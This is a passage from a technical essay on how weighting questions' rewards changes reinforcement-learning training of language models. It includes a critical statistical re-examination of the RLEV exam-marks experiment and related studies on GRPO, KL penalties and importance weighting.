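where the variance is taken over the model's own answers to each question and then averaged over the training questions. Cutting the variance to a thousandth makes this minimum time ten times as long. A reward model that ranks every pair of answers correctly can therefore teach more slowly than a less accurate one, if it gives nearly equal scores to the answers that the policy tends to produce. Razin and colleagues found the same pattern in experiments with models of up to eight billion parameters.

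For a right-or-wrong question with weight v and pass rate p, the reward variance is v²p(1 − p). It shrinks as the pass rate approaches zero or one, which is consistent with the weak pull of very hard and very easy questions. The dose and storage questions both have a reward variance of 0.36, but under RLOO the storage question has the larger factor in front of D, so the two measures are not interchangeable. The theorem also gives only a minimum time, so a high variance doesn't guarantee fast learning.

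Multiplying all the rewards by ten makes their variance 100 times as large, which would speed up training if the formula were taken literally. Razin and colleagues normalise the rewards in their experiments so that such changes of scale aren't mistaken for better separation between answers. Larger rewards act like a higher learning rate under the plain gradient steps their theorem describes, but Adam would cancel most of that effect.

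### An absolute total and a relative signal

The model's expected exam total is an absolute score. RLOO's average update follows the gradient of that total exactly, because p(1 − p)D is the gradient of a question's pass rate. The factor p(1 − p) therefore doesn't distort the update if the designer's goal is the total. The dose question, at a pass rate of 90%, can add at most 0.2 points to the total, while the storage question can still add 0.6, so it makes sense for the storage question to have more influence on the update.

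The same reasoning fails for hard questions. A 10-point question with a pass rate of 1% could add 9.9 points to the total, but its effective weight is only 0.099, about half that of the dose question. The gradient measures how quickly the total would rise with a small step from the current policy, and a model that almost never finds a correct answer has little to learn from. At a pass rate of zero, the question has no effect on the comparison among rollouts, whatever its finite weight, just as the 35-point exam question had none when everybody failed it.

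Bay and Yearick show that, for large groups, GRPO raises the sum of 2 arcsin √p over the questions, a result they credit to earlier work by Thrampoulidis and colleagues. So GRPO does not follow the gradient of the exam total, even on average. In the arcsine sum, raising the dose question from 90% to 100% counts 3.2 times as much as raising the storage question from 50% to 60%. In exam points, it counts 1.7 times as much. If the designer raised the value of the dose question from 2 points to 200, the ratio in exam points would become 167, but the ratio in the arcsine sum would still be 3.2.

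## When question weights change the final policy

RLOO trains a model towards the highest exam total, and GRPO trains it towards the highest arcsine sum. A model that answers every question correctly every time maximizes both. The size of an update affects how fast a model improves on a question, but it doesn't by itself determine where training ends.

Suppose some policy reaches the highest possible pass rate, pᵢ*, on every question at once. Any other policy has pass rates pᵢ that are no higher, so for positive weights vᵢ,

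$$p_i \le p_i^* \ \text{ for every } i \quad\Rightarrow\quad \sum_i v_i\,p_i \;\le\; \sum_i v_i\,p_i^*$$

The two totals are equal only if pᵢ = pᵢ* for every question, because any shortfall on a question with positive weight lowers the total. The same policy is therefore best whether the weights are 1 and 1 or 1,000 and 1.

Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, come close to stating this result. They show that several training methods each maximise the average, over questions, of some increasing function of the pass rate. For REINFORCE the function is the pass rate itself, and for methods that learn only from correct answers it is close to the logarithm. If the policy is flexible enough and training finds the global maximum, the choice of function does not matter, because the best policy puts all its probability on correct answers. Multiplying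 a pass rate by a positive weight also gives an increasing function, so the argument extends to question weights. Davis and Recht add that the function may still affect how training proceeds, and that its practical effect is hard to guess when there are several questions.

Many policies tie for best. Dymetman (2026) points out in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that a right-or-wrong reward gives the same score to a model that always repeats one correct answer and a model that varies among many correct ones. Question weights could influence which of these policies training reaches without changing the exam total.

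Question weights can change the final pass rates when questions compete for limited model capacity, when a penalty keeps the model near its starting point, or when training stops early.

### Questions that compete for capacity

Suppose a model devotes a share e of its capacity to questions about dangerous doses and the rest to questions about storing drugs. Its pass rates are √e and √(1 − e), so each extra bit of capacity helps less than the one before. With weights v₁ and v₂, the expected total is

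$$v_1\sqrt{e} + v_2\sqrt{1-e}$$

At the maximum, moving a little capacity from one type to the other gains nothing. This requires v₁/√e = v₂/√(1 − e), which gives

$$e = \frac{v_1^2}{v_1^2+v_2^2}$$

| Weights (dose, storage) | Best share for dose questions | Dose pass rate | Storage pass rate | Gain in points over an equal split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0.50 | 71% | 71% | 0% |
| 2 and 1.2 | 0.74 | 86% | 51% | 3% |
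| 5 and 1 | 0.96 | 98% | 20% | 20% |

Weights of 2 and 1.2 change the best policy so much that the model now fails about half the storage questions. But the new policy earns only 3% more points than an equal split, so a designer who looked only at the total might conclude that the weights had little effect.

The split also depends on how quickly the returns diminish. If the pass rates were e and 1 − e, with no diminishing returns, even weights of 2 and 1.9 would send all the capacity to the dose questions.

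In *Scaling Laws for Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, Fernandes, Ghorbani and colleagues (2023) directly measured how weights divide a translation model's capacity between language pairs. They trained over 200 models with 20 million to 1 billion parameters. They set the weight of a language pair, such as English to German, by its share of the training examples, which on average has the same effect as multiplying its loss. They used enough data and training time that model size was the main limit on performance.

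For translation out of English, a model with N parameters and a weight of p on one language pair did about as well as a model with pN parameters trained on that pair alone. A weight of 30% in a billion-parameter model therefore bought roughly the performance of a separate 300-million-parameter model. This division of capacity was the same at every model size, but its consequences were not. Fernandes and colleagues found that the loss on a language pair follows

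$$L = b\,N^{-\alpha} + L_\infty$$

and that the weights affect only b. The difference in loss between two weightings therefore shrinks as N grows.

More weight doesn't always lead to more learning. *On the Pareto Front of Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2023) describes cases in which a model became worse at translating a language with little training data when that language got a larger sampling share. A likely reason is that the model saw the same few examples too often. A designer who puts most of the reward on a handful of valuable questions could run into the same problem.

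### What people do when they know the points

Psychologists study a human version of this competition called value-directed remembering. Participants see a series of items, each with the number of points they will earn for recalling it. *Prioritizing meaning* summarises the general finding that people selectively learn and recall the more valuable items.

Babu, Jantz and colleagues (2026), in *Strategy effects and value directed recall of sub- and supra-span word lists*, tested whether points still affect recall when the whole list fits in memory. In one experiment, 44 students saw lists of 3, 6, 9 or 12 words and knew the length of each list in advance. Each word was worth between 1 and 12 points. On three-word lists, the students recalled almost every word, and the points made no difference. On longer lists, they recalled more of the words worth 9 to 12 points than of those worth 1 to 4.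 This difference was 3.1 times its standard error for six words, 5.2 times for nine and 6.5 times for twelve. Babu and colleagues conclude that on longer lists people remembered valuable words at the expense of the others.

Limited memory is only part of the explanation. When another 46 students didn't know how long each list would be, the points affected recall even on three-word lists, apparently because the students had to prepare for a long one. In a later online experiment, 125 people knew the length in advance, and the points made no difference on four-word lists, even though recall was not perfect. People evidently choose a strategy after reading the points. Question weights normally aren't part of a model's input during training and affect it only through the updates, so the experiment illustrates competition but isn't evidence about reinforcement learning.

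### When learning one question helps another

Weights matter less if the capacity spent on one type of question also helps with the other. In the dose and storage example, let a fraction s of the capacity for each type serve the other type as well. The pass rates become

$$\sqrt{e + s(1-e)} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sqrt{(1-e) + s\,e}$$

With weights of 5 and 1 and no sharing, the best policy has pass rates of 98% and 20%. If s is 0.5, it has pass rates of 100% and 71%, and its advantage over an equal split falls from 20% to 10%. If s is 1, both pass rates are 100% however the model divides its capacity, so the weights have no effect.

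If training on one question also improves the others, changing the question weights may barely change the final policy. Similarly, changing the weights on a long test with positively correlated items barely changes the ranking of examinees, because every item reflects the same ability. But test correlations only describe how examinees differ, so two questions can correlate strongly across a class even if practising one doesn't improve performance on the other. A designer therefore has to measure by experiment how much a training update on one question changes the pass rate on another.

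Fernandes and colleagues found that language pairs helped each other substantially in translation into English, so each did better than its share of the parameters would suggest. They found little such help in translation out of English, where it made no clear difference whether the second language alongside German was French or Chinese. The similarity of two tasks therefore does not reliably predict whether they will compete.

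Tasks may compete less in reinforcement learning than in supervised fine-tuning. *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (2026) argues that their gradients interfere much less, partly because the model learns from its own answers and partly because subtracting a baseline leaves only small residual updates. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate answers from an outside source, which requires larger changes that overlap more across tasks.

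*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) compares a model trained by reinforcement learning on maths alone with one trained on several domains. On the 30 problems of the AIME 2025 maths competition, with 64 attempts at each, joint training raised the success rate on 16 problems, lowered it on 11 and left 3 unchanged. The paper describes this as a small amount of interference, outweighed by the gains. But if help and harm were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 16 to 11 would occur about 44% of the time, so this is weak evidence of a net benefit. The results do suggest that some questions gain from shared training while others lose, so question weights could have some effect on the final policy.

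### A penalty for leaving the starting model

With a KL penalty, the weights can change the best policy even if the questions don't compete. Dymetman restates a known result for a penalty of strength β. The best policy multiplies the starting probability of every answer by exp(reward/β) and then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. On a question with weight v, every correct answer gets a factor of exp(v/β) and every incorrect answer a factor of 1. If the pass rate is p before training and p′ under the best policy, then

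$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = e^{v/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

*Beyond the Last Loop* (2026) gives the equivalent formula for an unweighted question, with a penalty for diverging from a teacher model instead of the starting model. The table uses β = 1.

| Pass rate at the start | v = 1.2 | v = 2 | v = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 77% | 88% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 3.2% | 6.9% | 99.6% |

The first update doesn't reliably indicate the best policy under the penalty, as the bottom right-hand entry shows. A 10-point question with a pass rate of 1% has little effect on that update, but the best policy answers it correctly almost every time. Training may never reach that policy.

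The effect depends on the strength of the penalty, β. If β is 0.1 instead of 1, a model that starts with a 50% chance of answering a question correctly ends above 99.99%, whether the question's weight is 1.2 or 2. Dymetman proves that as β approaches zero, the best policy approaches the starting model restricted to its correct answers, and this limit is the same for all positive weights. In practice, a network can't represent every possible set of probabilities, and Dymetman argues that lowering β then tends to concentrate the model on a few correct answers.

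This effect of the weights disappears under GRPO, which divides them out of the advantages, and in the many runs that have no penalty.

### Training that stops early

Even without competition or a penalty, weights affect a model that hasn't finished learning. We can isolate this effect by giving each question its own parameter θ, with a pass rate of p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). The exact gradient of vp is then vp(1 − p). The table tracks two questions that start at 50%, with a learning rate of 0.1.

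| Training steps | Pass rate with v = 1.2 | Pass rate with v = 2 | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 57% | 62% | 5 |
| 50 | 79% | 87% | 8 |
| 500 | 98.1% | 98.9% | 0.8 |
| 5,000 | 99.8% | 99.9% | 0.1 |

The gap widens and then closes. The more valuable question would show a clear benefit if training stopped after 50 steps, but almost none if it stopped after 5,000.

Real training runs often stop while the model is still improving. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that performance usually levels off only late in training, far beyond what most runs with a limited computing budget can reach.

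Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to test which training choices change how fast a model improves and which change its final pass rate. They fitted an S-shaped curve to each run and estimated the pass rate at which it would level off. Choices such as the order of the questions mainly changed the speed. Dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation, dividing them by the batch's, or leaving them undivided made little difference, even though these options weight questions differently according to their pass rates. Other choices raised the estimated final pass rate. For instance, more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61.

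The three kinds of normalisation gave similar results, as one would expect if reweighting mostly affected speed. But Khatri and colleagues measured the average pass rate on 1,000 held-out maths problems, all weighted equally. If a method had improved results on some problems at the expense of others, the average might not have shown it. A ceiling of 0.61 also means the model never gets close to answering everything, so it may still have to give up some questions to gain others.

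### Example weights that fade in supervised training

Researchers in supervised learning had found that weights could have a temporary effect before anyone weighted the rewards of language models. In supervised learning, importance weighting usually corrects for a difference between the training data and the data a model will face later. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (Kimura and Hino, 2024) describes the standard method, which weights each example by how much more common its kind is in the later data than in the training data. Reward weights instead reflect a designer's judgement of value, but both kinds of weight multiply an example's contribution to training.

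Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs using 5,000 photographs of each. They weighted the two classes in ratios from 256:1 to 1:256 and trained for 1,000 passes through the data (epochs). Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network labelled as dogs. By the end, there was no clear relationship between the weights and that number.

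They also checked whether networks with different weights agreed on individual images. They took a majority vote over nine runs for each of 17 weightings, and on average 82% of the weightings agreed on a test image. Among single runs that differed only in their random starting point, 78% agreed. Voting removes some noise, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but there is no sign in them that the weights mattered more than the starting point.

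The loss function helps explain why the effect fades. Once a network classifies an example correctly by a margin m, the example's weighted loss is roughly

$$w\,e^{-m} = e^{-(m-\ln w)}$$

A weight of 256 therefore acts like reducing the margin by 5.5. A network that already fits all its data can keep lowering the loss by increasing every margin, and a fixed difference of 5.5 becomes negligible as the margins grow.

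Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, proved a version of this for linear classifiers. If a boundary can separate the two classes perfectly, gradient descent approaches the boundary that lies as far as possible from the nearest examples, whatever the weights. The bound on the remaining difference after t steps shrinks in proportion to 1/log t, so going from 1,000 steps to 1,000,000 only halves the bound. Putting more weight on the examples closest to the boundary can speed up the approach. If no boundary separates the classes perfectly, the classifier has to make some errors, and the weights affect the final solution by determining which errors are penalized most.

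Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, extended the theory to very wide networks and to weights that change during training but eventually settle at positive values. They also found that penalizing large parameters restores the weights' influence only if the penalty is strong enough to substantially reduce performance on the training data. Byrd and Lipton had found that such a penalty restored some of the effect, but that dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not.

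Language models usually train for too short a time for the weights' effect to fade. When Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT to recognise paraphrases, predictions under the more extreme weights took over 100 epochs to settle, whereas people normally fine-tune BERT for three or four. *Upweighting Easy Samples in Fine-Tuning Mitigates Forgetting* (2025) found that weights also change the outcome for a larger model, Gemma 2 2B. Giving easy examples more weight while the model learned maths helped it keep its general abilities. Weighting individual tokens instead of whole examples made the maths harder to learn.

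Weights may affect larger models less than smaller ones. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) cites earlier work that found this, but it studies the opposite case, in which only the last layer is retrained and there are too few parameters to fit all the data.

None of these proofs directly covers reinforcement learning. They assume fixed examples with known labels, and a loss that keeps pushing the network towards one particular solution even after it classifies every example correctly. A right-or-wrong reward is the same for every policy that always answers correctly, so two runs with different question weights could both reach a perfect score but answer in different ways.

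## The experiment that used exam marks as rewards

Yu and colleagues weighted 100,000 training questions by their exam marks. They call the method Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Human Values, or RLEV. Each model went through the questions only once, so training may have ended early enough for the weights to affect what the model had learned.

### From marks to rewards

The questions come from exams in many subjects, mostly in Chinese, and subject experts wrote the reference answers. Another 8,000 questions, all from other exams, form the test set.

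Exams have different totals, so Yu and colleagues define a question's value v as its share of the marks in its exam. An incorrect answer earns nothing, and a correct one earns

$$r = 1 + \min(10v,\, 1)$$

A question worth 10 marks out of 100 has a value of 0.1 and earns a reward of 2. A question worth 2 marks earns 1.2. The first question is worth 5 times as many marks as the second but earns only 1.67 times the reward. A question worth 20 marks also earns 2, because the formula caps the bonus at 1.

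Without the guaranteed reward of 1, a reward proportional to the marks would be close to zero for most questions, and the model might not learn to answer them. The cap is meant to stop a few very large rewards from destabilising training. But the reward no longer matches the exam total. Suppose a change to the model gains one 10-mark question and loses two 2-mark questions. The exam total rises by 6 marks, but the total reward falls by 0.4, so training would discourage the change.

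The weights are mild across the training set. The average value is 0.02, so the average reward for a correct answer is about 1.2, of which 1 is the same for every question. Because the rewards lie between 1 and 2, their standard deviation can be at most 0.4, or one third of the mean. Only 1.18% of the training questions are worth more than a tenth of their exam.

### What the weighted models gained

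Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 base models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. They used REINFORCE++, RLOO and GRPO on each size, once with a reward of 1 for every correct answer and once with the weighted reward. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, judged whether the final answer matched the reference. Its judgements are probably good enough for this purpose. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (Su, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared the 72B model's judgements with GPT-4o's on college-level exam questions and found a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

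The table shows results with equal rewards, then with weighted rewards. Value-weighted accuracy is the share of the available value that the model earns.

| Algorithm and size | Accuracy (%) | Value-weighted accuracy (%) | Average answer length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE++, 7B | 63.8 → 65.3 | 55.0 → 57.0 | 168 → 85 |
| REINFORCE++, 32B | 67.7 → 71.0 | 57.6 → 61.9 | 226 → 69 |
| RLOO, 7B | 65.9 → 66.6 | 56.7 → 58.9 | 186 → 86 |
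| RLOO, 32B | 70.9 → 72.3 | 60.9 → 63.3 | 346 → 79 |
| GRPO, 7B | 65.7 → 66.2 | 56.0 → 57.7 | 251 → 100 |
| GRPO, 32B | 70.6 → 71.3 | 59.9 → 61.7 | 169 → 148 |

Value-weighted accuracy rises in all six pairings, by 2.4 points on average. If the weights had no effect and the pairings were independent, the chance of six rises would be 1 in 64. Plain accuracy also rises every time, by about 1.4 points on average, so the weighted models did not have to get more low-mark questions wrong to get more high-mark ones right.

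Yu and colleagues also ran two controls with the 7B model and RLOO. In one, they shuffled the values across the training questions, which kept the mix of large and small rewards but broke their connection to the marks. Value-weighted accuracy was 57.4%, compared with 58.9% for the real values and 56.7% for equal rewards. In the other, every correct answer earned 1.2, and value-weighted accuracy was 55.1%. They conclude that the gain came from matching rewards to marks, not from larger rewards alone.

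The weighted models did somewhat better on outside benchmarks too. On GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, the 32B model rose from 39.9% to 43.4%, or seven more correct answers out of 198. It also rose from 34.0% to 36.2% on SuperGPQA, which covers many graduate subjects. Its score on the general benchmark MMLU-Pro stayed at 63.0%. The 7B model fell from 31.8% to 31.3% on GPQA Diamond and gained a point or less on the other benchmarks. All these benchmarks count every question equally, so gains on them suggest a better model overall rather than one that concentrates on valuable questions.

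### Better overall, or better on valuable questions

A model can raise its value-weighted accuracy simply by answering more questions correctly. With c equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, the measure splits into two parts:

$$\frac{\sum_i v_i c_i}{\sum_i v_i} = \text{accuracy} + \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(v,c)}{\bar v}$$

The covariance is computed across the test questions, and v̄ is their average value. The covariance is negative for every model in the table because all of them do worse on more valuable questions. Across the twelve models, accuracy and value-weighted accuracy correlate at 0.96, partly because the larger models do better on both.

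If the weights direct a model towards valuable questions, the gap between its accuracy and its value-weighted accuracy should shrink, and it does in all six pairings, by 0.5 to 1.5 points. Value-weighted accuracy rises by 2.4 points on average, of which 1.4 points match the rise in plain accuracy and the other point comes from the narrower gap. The narrower gap is better evidence for the weights than the rise in value-weighted accuracy alone.

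Yu and colleagues also report results for the most and least valuable fifths of the test questions. Averaged over the six pairings, accuracy rose by 2.4 points on the most valuable fifth and by 1.0 on the least valuable. Accuracy rose more on the most valuable fifth in every pairing except RLOO with the 32B model.

But the valuable questions were also harder. With equal rewards, the models answered 58% of the most valuable fifth correctly and 73% of the least valuable fifth, so they had more room to improve on the valuable ones. The weighted models removed about 5.7% of the errors on valuable questions and 3.5% of those on the others, which is a less striking difference. Anything that helps on hard questions would narrow the gap in the same way, even if it had nothing to do with marks. This weight-difficulty confound is a realistic concern, because in the arithmetic experiment by Heckel and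 colleagues, favouring questions with low pass rates improved the final result without any importance weights.

In another RLEV test, Yu and colleagues replaced the exam marks with difficulty labels. They took 10,000 questions from WebInstruct-verified, an English data set with five levels from primary school to PhD, and assigned the levels 1, 2, 4, 6 and 8 marks out of 100. They also tried marks from a Qwen2.5-7B model that they had trained to predict a question's marks. Its predictions on the exam test set correlated at 0.91 with the real marks.

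| Algorithm | Equal rewards | Difficulty labels | Predicted marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE++ | 16.9% | 19.3% | 19.6% |
| RLOO | 18.0% | 18.4% | 19.1% |
| GRPO | 17.0% | 18.7% | 18.2% |

The figures are value-weighted accuracies, and the untrained model scored 17.0%. Yu and colleagues see the results as evidence that RLEV tolerates imprecise values. The results fit the rival explanation equally well, because the labels contain no information about importance beyond difficulty. The test set has only 1,000 questions, so an accuracy of 20% has a standard error of 1.3 points. Only ten of the questions are PhD-level, so a weighted model that rises from 0% to 10% on them has answered one more correctly.

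### Gains where the weights should cancel

GRPO cancels question weights, so equal and weighted rewards should produce the same updates, apart from random sampling differences. Yet the two GRPO pairings gained 1.7 and 1.8 points of value-weighted accuracy. Their gaps narrowed by 1.2 and 1.1 points, about as much as with RLOO, where the weights do affect the updates.

The strength of this objection depends on the version of GRPO. Dr. GRPO, which omits the division by the standard deviation, would keep the weights. A drift penalty included in the reward before the division would also preserve a little of their effect. Yu and colleagues cite the original method, which divides, but do not say whether they changed it. They also do not report the optimiser, any KL penalty, the number of rollouts per question or the number of runs per condition. They link to their data but not to their code.

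The best clue to the missing settings is an earlier paper by Su and colleagues, whose team overlaps with RLEV's. It used the same learning rate, batch size, length limits and single pass through the data. Su and colleagues sampled four answers per question, used a KL coefficient of 0.01 and normalised the rewards over each batch before subtracting the penalty. They didn't test GRPO, but batch normalisation wouldn't restore the effect of the weights, because it shifts and rescales all the rewards in a group by the same amounts. If RLEV also used these settings and kept GRPO's division, the marks could affect training only through the small KL penalty. The GRPO gains would then come mainly from chance or an unreported difference between the runs.

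### Nine runs of one model

The 7B model with RLOO has the most runs. The 10 in the reward formula is an adjustable setting, α. Yu and colleagues tried five values of α and also tried α = 10 without the cap.

| Reward for a correct answer | Accuracy | Value-weighted accuracy | Gap in points | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for every question | 65.9% | 56.7% | 9.2 | 186 |
| 1.2 for every question | 65.3% | 55.1% | 10.2 | 358 |
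| Shuffled values | 66.4% | 57.4% | 9.0 | 281 |
| Real values, α = 1 | 66.4% | 58.1% | 8.3 | 102 |
| Real values, α = 5 | 66.1% | 56.8% | 9.3 | 141 |
| Real values, α = 10 | 66.6% | 58.9% | 7.7 | 86 |
| Real values, α = 15 | 66.3% | 58.1% | 8.2 | 62 |
| Real values, α = 20 | 66.1% | 56.8% | 9.3 | 158 |
| Real values, α = 10, no cap | 66.4% | 57.6% | 8.8 | 202 |

Raising every reward from 1 to 1.2 should change very little. If RLEV used the earlier team's batch normalisation, which removes any common multiplier before the penalty is applied, it would change nothing. The first two rows would then be the same experiment with different random draws, and chance alone would explain the 1.6-point difference in value-weighted accuracy and the almost twofold difference in answer length. Without batch normalisation, Adam would still cancel most of the change. Under plain gradient descent, the increase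 would act like a 20% higher learning rate, and any KL penalty would be 17% weaker relative to the reward. Neither effect seems likely to double the length of the answers, though we can't rule it out without the settings.

The results for α also look erratic. With α = 1, a 10-mark question earns 1.1 and a 2-mark question earns 1.02, so the rewards are almost equal. Value-weighted accuracy still rises by 1.4 points over equal rewards, nearly two thirds of the gain with α = 10. With α = 5, the rewards differ much more, but the gain is only 0.1 points. Accuracy may fall at α = 20 because the cap then applies to every question worth at least 5% of its exam, which erases the differences among them. The result for α = 5, which is worse than for both 1 and 10, is harder to explain.

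The comparison with shuffled values is also less favourable than it first appears, because the 58.9% is the best of five settings, while the shuffled control was run only once. The average over the five settings is 57.7%, just 0.3 points above the control, and two of the five scored below it. If Yu and colleagues chose α = 10 from these test scores (they mention no separate validation set), part of the 1.5-point difference comes from choosing the best of five results. This doesn't explain the gains in the other five pairings, which used the same α with a different algorithm or model size.

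Pooling the nine runs gives a fairer estimate. The six with real values average 57.7%, and the three without average 56.4%. If we treat the runs within each group as repeats despite their different settings, the difference of 1.3 points has a standard error of about 0.7. This weakly suggests a real effect, but chance could easily produce a difference this large.

Researchers who repeat their training runs find variation of similar size. For models trained to write code, *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) reports standard deviations of 0.7 to 1.0 points across three runs at 7B and below 0.5 at 32B. The three nearly identical 8B RLOO runs in *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) differed by up to 1.6 points on familiar tasks and 2.0 on unfamiliar ones, though much of the variation on individual benchmarks came from the small number of test tasks. In a more extreme case, *Why2Speak* (2026) reports one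 effect as +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110 in three runs with the same reward. The differences between these runs were larger than the difference between the two rewards being compared.

If RLEV's runs vary as much as the coding runs, chance could explain many of the differences at 7B. The gains of 1.8 to 4.3 points at 32B are harder to explain by chance. But much of those gains is a rise in plain accuracy, and one of the three pairings uses GRPO.

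### Why the answers became shorter

Answer length fell by more, and more consistently, than accuracy rose. The average fell from 202 to 90 tokens for the 7B models and from 247 to 99 for the 32B models. Of the eleven exam runs with real values, ten averaged between 62 and 158 tokens, and the other, which had no cap, averaged 202. The eight exam runs without real values averaged between 168 and 358. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, even though length varies a lot among runs with equal rewards.

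Yu and colleagues explain it through the special token that ends an answer. At any point in an answer, let π be the probability that the model ends it there, p_stop the chance of being correct if it does, and p_go the average chance if it continues. If a correct answer earns s, the gradient for the end token's logit (the score that the network converts into a probability) is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_{\text{end}}} = s\,\pi(1-\pi)\,(p_{\text{stop}} - p_{\text{go}})$$

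When stopping is more likely to give a correct answer, the update makes stopping more probable, and a larger s strengthens this effect. Yu and colleagues argue that the model therefore learns to stop as soon as it has enough for a correct answer. But s is always positive, so it cannot change the sign of the gradient. When continuing is the better choice, a larger s strengthens the update toward continuing by the same factor.

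The formula also predicts the biggest changes on high-value questions. A question worth 10 marks has an s of 2, while one worth very few marks has an s close to 1, almost the same as with equal rewards. The weights should therefore have little direct effect on when the model ends its answers to low-value questions. In the examples that Yu and colleagues plot, however, the weighted model is far more likely than the baseline to stop early on low-value questions and less likely to stop early on valuable ones. They attribute the second pattern to a stronger signal to continue when more tokens would help. That could be right, but this signal would lengthen the answers to valuable questions and leave the others nearly unchanged, so the average length should rise.

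Updates on one question can change the answers to others, so a formula for a single question isn't conclusive. The controls support the same conclusion, though. With α = 1, the rewards barely exceed 1 for nearly all questions, but the average answer has only 102 tokens. With shuffled values, the rewards have the same distribution as with real values at α = 10, and the average answer has 281 tokens. Under GRPO at 7B, the average length fell from 251 to 100 tokens, although the weights should have cancelled.

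The reward also depends little on the length of the answer. The judge checks only the final part, so a correct 80-token answer gets the same reward as a correct 300-token answer. Length could then drift from run to run without much effect on accuracy. This would explain the wide range among the runs without real values, but not the clean split between the two groups. The split might come from an unreported difference in settings or code, or from some effect of real values that the end-token formula leaves out.

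Shorter answers are useful whatever their cause, because they take less computation to generate. They also account for most of the improvement in "value density", which is value-weighted accuracy divided by average length. For the 7B model with RLOO, value density rises from 0.30 to 0.68, almost entirely because the answers are shorter.

### Later training with question weights

Nobody seems to have published an independent replication of RLEV, but Pang, Ye and colleagues (2026) used question weights for a different purpose in *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?*. They trained models to answer questions about images with fewer of the errors that people tend to miss. For one photograph, 80% of checkers noticed a false claim about a cloudless sky, but only 20% noticed a false suggestion that a boat was wooden.

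They built a set of 2,728 questions and had 65 volunteers check the claims behind them, with five people per claim and a limit of 20 seconds. If a proportion a of the volunteers judged a claim correctly, the question's weight is

$$u = 1 + \lambda(1-a)$$

where λ sets the strength of the weighting. With λ = 1, a claim that fooled all five volunteers has twice the weight of one that fooled nobody. The weights are thus about as mild as RLEV's.

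The training method is based on DAPO, a variant of GRPO that discards groups whose answers are all correct or all wrong. Pang and colleagues subtract the group mean from the rewards but do not divide by the standard deviation, because that would cancel the question weights. Besides the fixed weights, they tested an adaptive version that raises λ when the weighted error rate exceeds a chosen limit and lowers it otherwise. The table shows accuracy on the questions whose errors people find hard to spot.

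| Model | Ordinary DAPO | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | Adaptive λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 44.5% | 47.1% | 50.7% | 54.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 58.9% | 60.7% | 59.6% | 64.7% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 56.8% | 57.0% | 63.8% | 65.1% |

Every weighted run did better than ordinary DAPO on the heavily weighted questions, though for the Qwen 7B model the stronger fixed weights helped less than the weaker ones. The adaptive version gained 5.8 to 9.7 points on these questions, compared with 0.3 to 1.4 points on questions whose errors people spot easily. The improvement was therefore mainly on the heavily weighted questions, and this pattern was much clearer than in RLEV.

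Ordinary DAPO divides by the standard deviation, so dropping the division could have contributed to these gains. Pang and colleagues checked this by removing the weights while still leaving out the division. Accuracy on the hard-to-spot errors was 7.4 to 11.9 points lower than with the adaptive weights, so dropping the division doesn't explain the result. Their GRPO experiment lacks this check. It compares ordinary GRPO with a weighted version that also drops the division, so its gain of 5.2 points could come from either change.

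The questions' weights are still confounded with their difficulty. Before training, the models answered 28% to 38% of the hard-to-spot questions correctly, compared with 50% to 66% of the easy-to-spot ones, so the heavily weighted questions were hard for the models as well as for people. The study has no shuffled control. It also gives only one figure per condition, with no measure of variation between training runs, and the test set contains only some of the 715 hard-to-spot questions. The results are good evidence that question weights can redirect learning when the algorithm preserves them, but they don't show whether weights based only on how hard the questions were for the models would have worked as well.

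### Shuffling among equally difficult questions

RLEV's control shuffles the values among questions, so larger rewards no longer go to more valuable questions or to harder ones. If the real values beat the shuffled ones, the cause could be the link to value or the link to difficulty. Shuffling the values only among questions of equal difficulty would keep the link to difficulty. If three questions with a 50% pass rate are worth 2, 4 and 10 marks, their values might become 10, 2 and 4, but none could swap with a question that has a 90% pass rate.

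The experiment needs models trained in four ways: with equal rewards, with fully shuffled values, with values shuffled within difficulty levels, and with the real values. Differences in their value-weighted accuracy would then distinguish between the explanations.

| Comparison | What a difference would measure |
|---|---|
| Real values against values shuffled within difficulty levels | The effect of marks beyond difficulty |
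| Values shuffled within difficulty levels against full shuffle | The effect of giving hard questions more weight |
| Full shuffle against equal rewards | The effect of uneven rewards as such |

The experiment needs a condition with equal rewards because uneven weights may do harm by themselves. For example, *GAW-PO* (2026) trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers and gives each token of a rejected answer its own weight. Its learned weights beat uniform weights with the same average by 2.09 points and random weights by 3.36, so a comparison with random weights alone would have overstated the benefit of choosing the weights well.

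Measuring the pass rates precisely enough would take a lot of compute. Sampling 64 answers to each of the 100,000 questions would produce 6.4 million answers, as many as 16 full training runs generate if RLEV used four rollouts per question. A random subset of 10,000 questions would need 640,000 answers.

RLOO is a suitable algorithm because it keeps the weights. A reward proportional to the marks would also make a stronger test than RLEV's formula, because it would preserve the full fivefold difference between a 10-mark and a 2-mark question.

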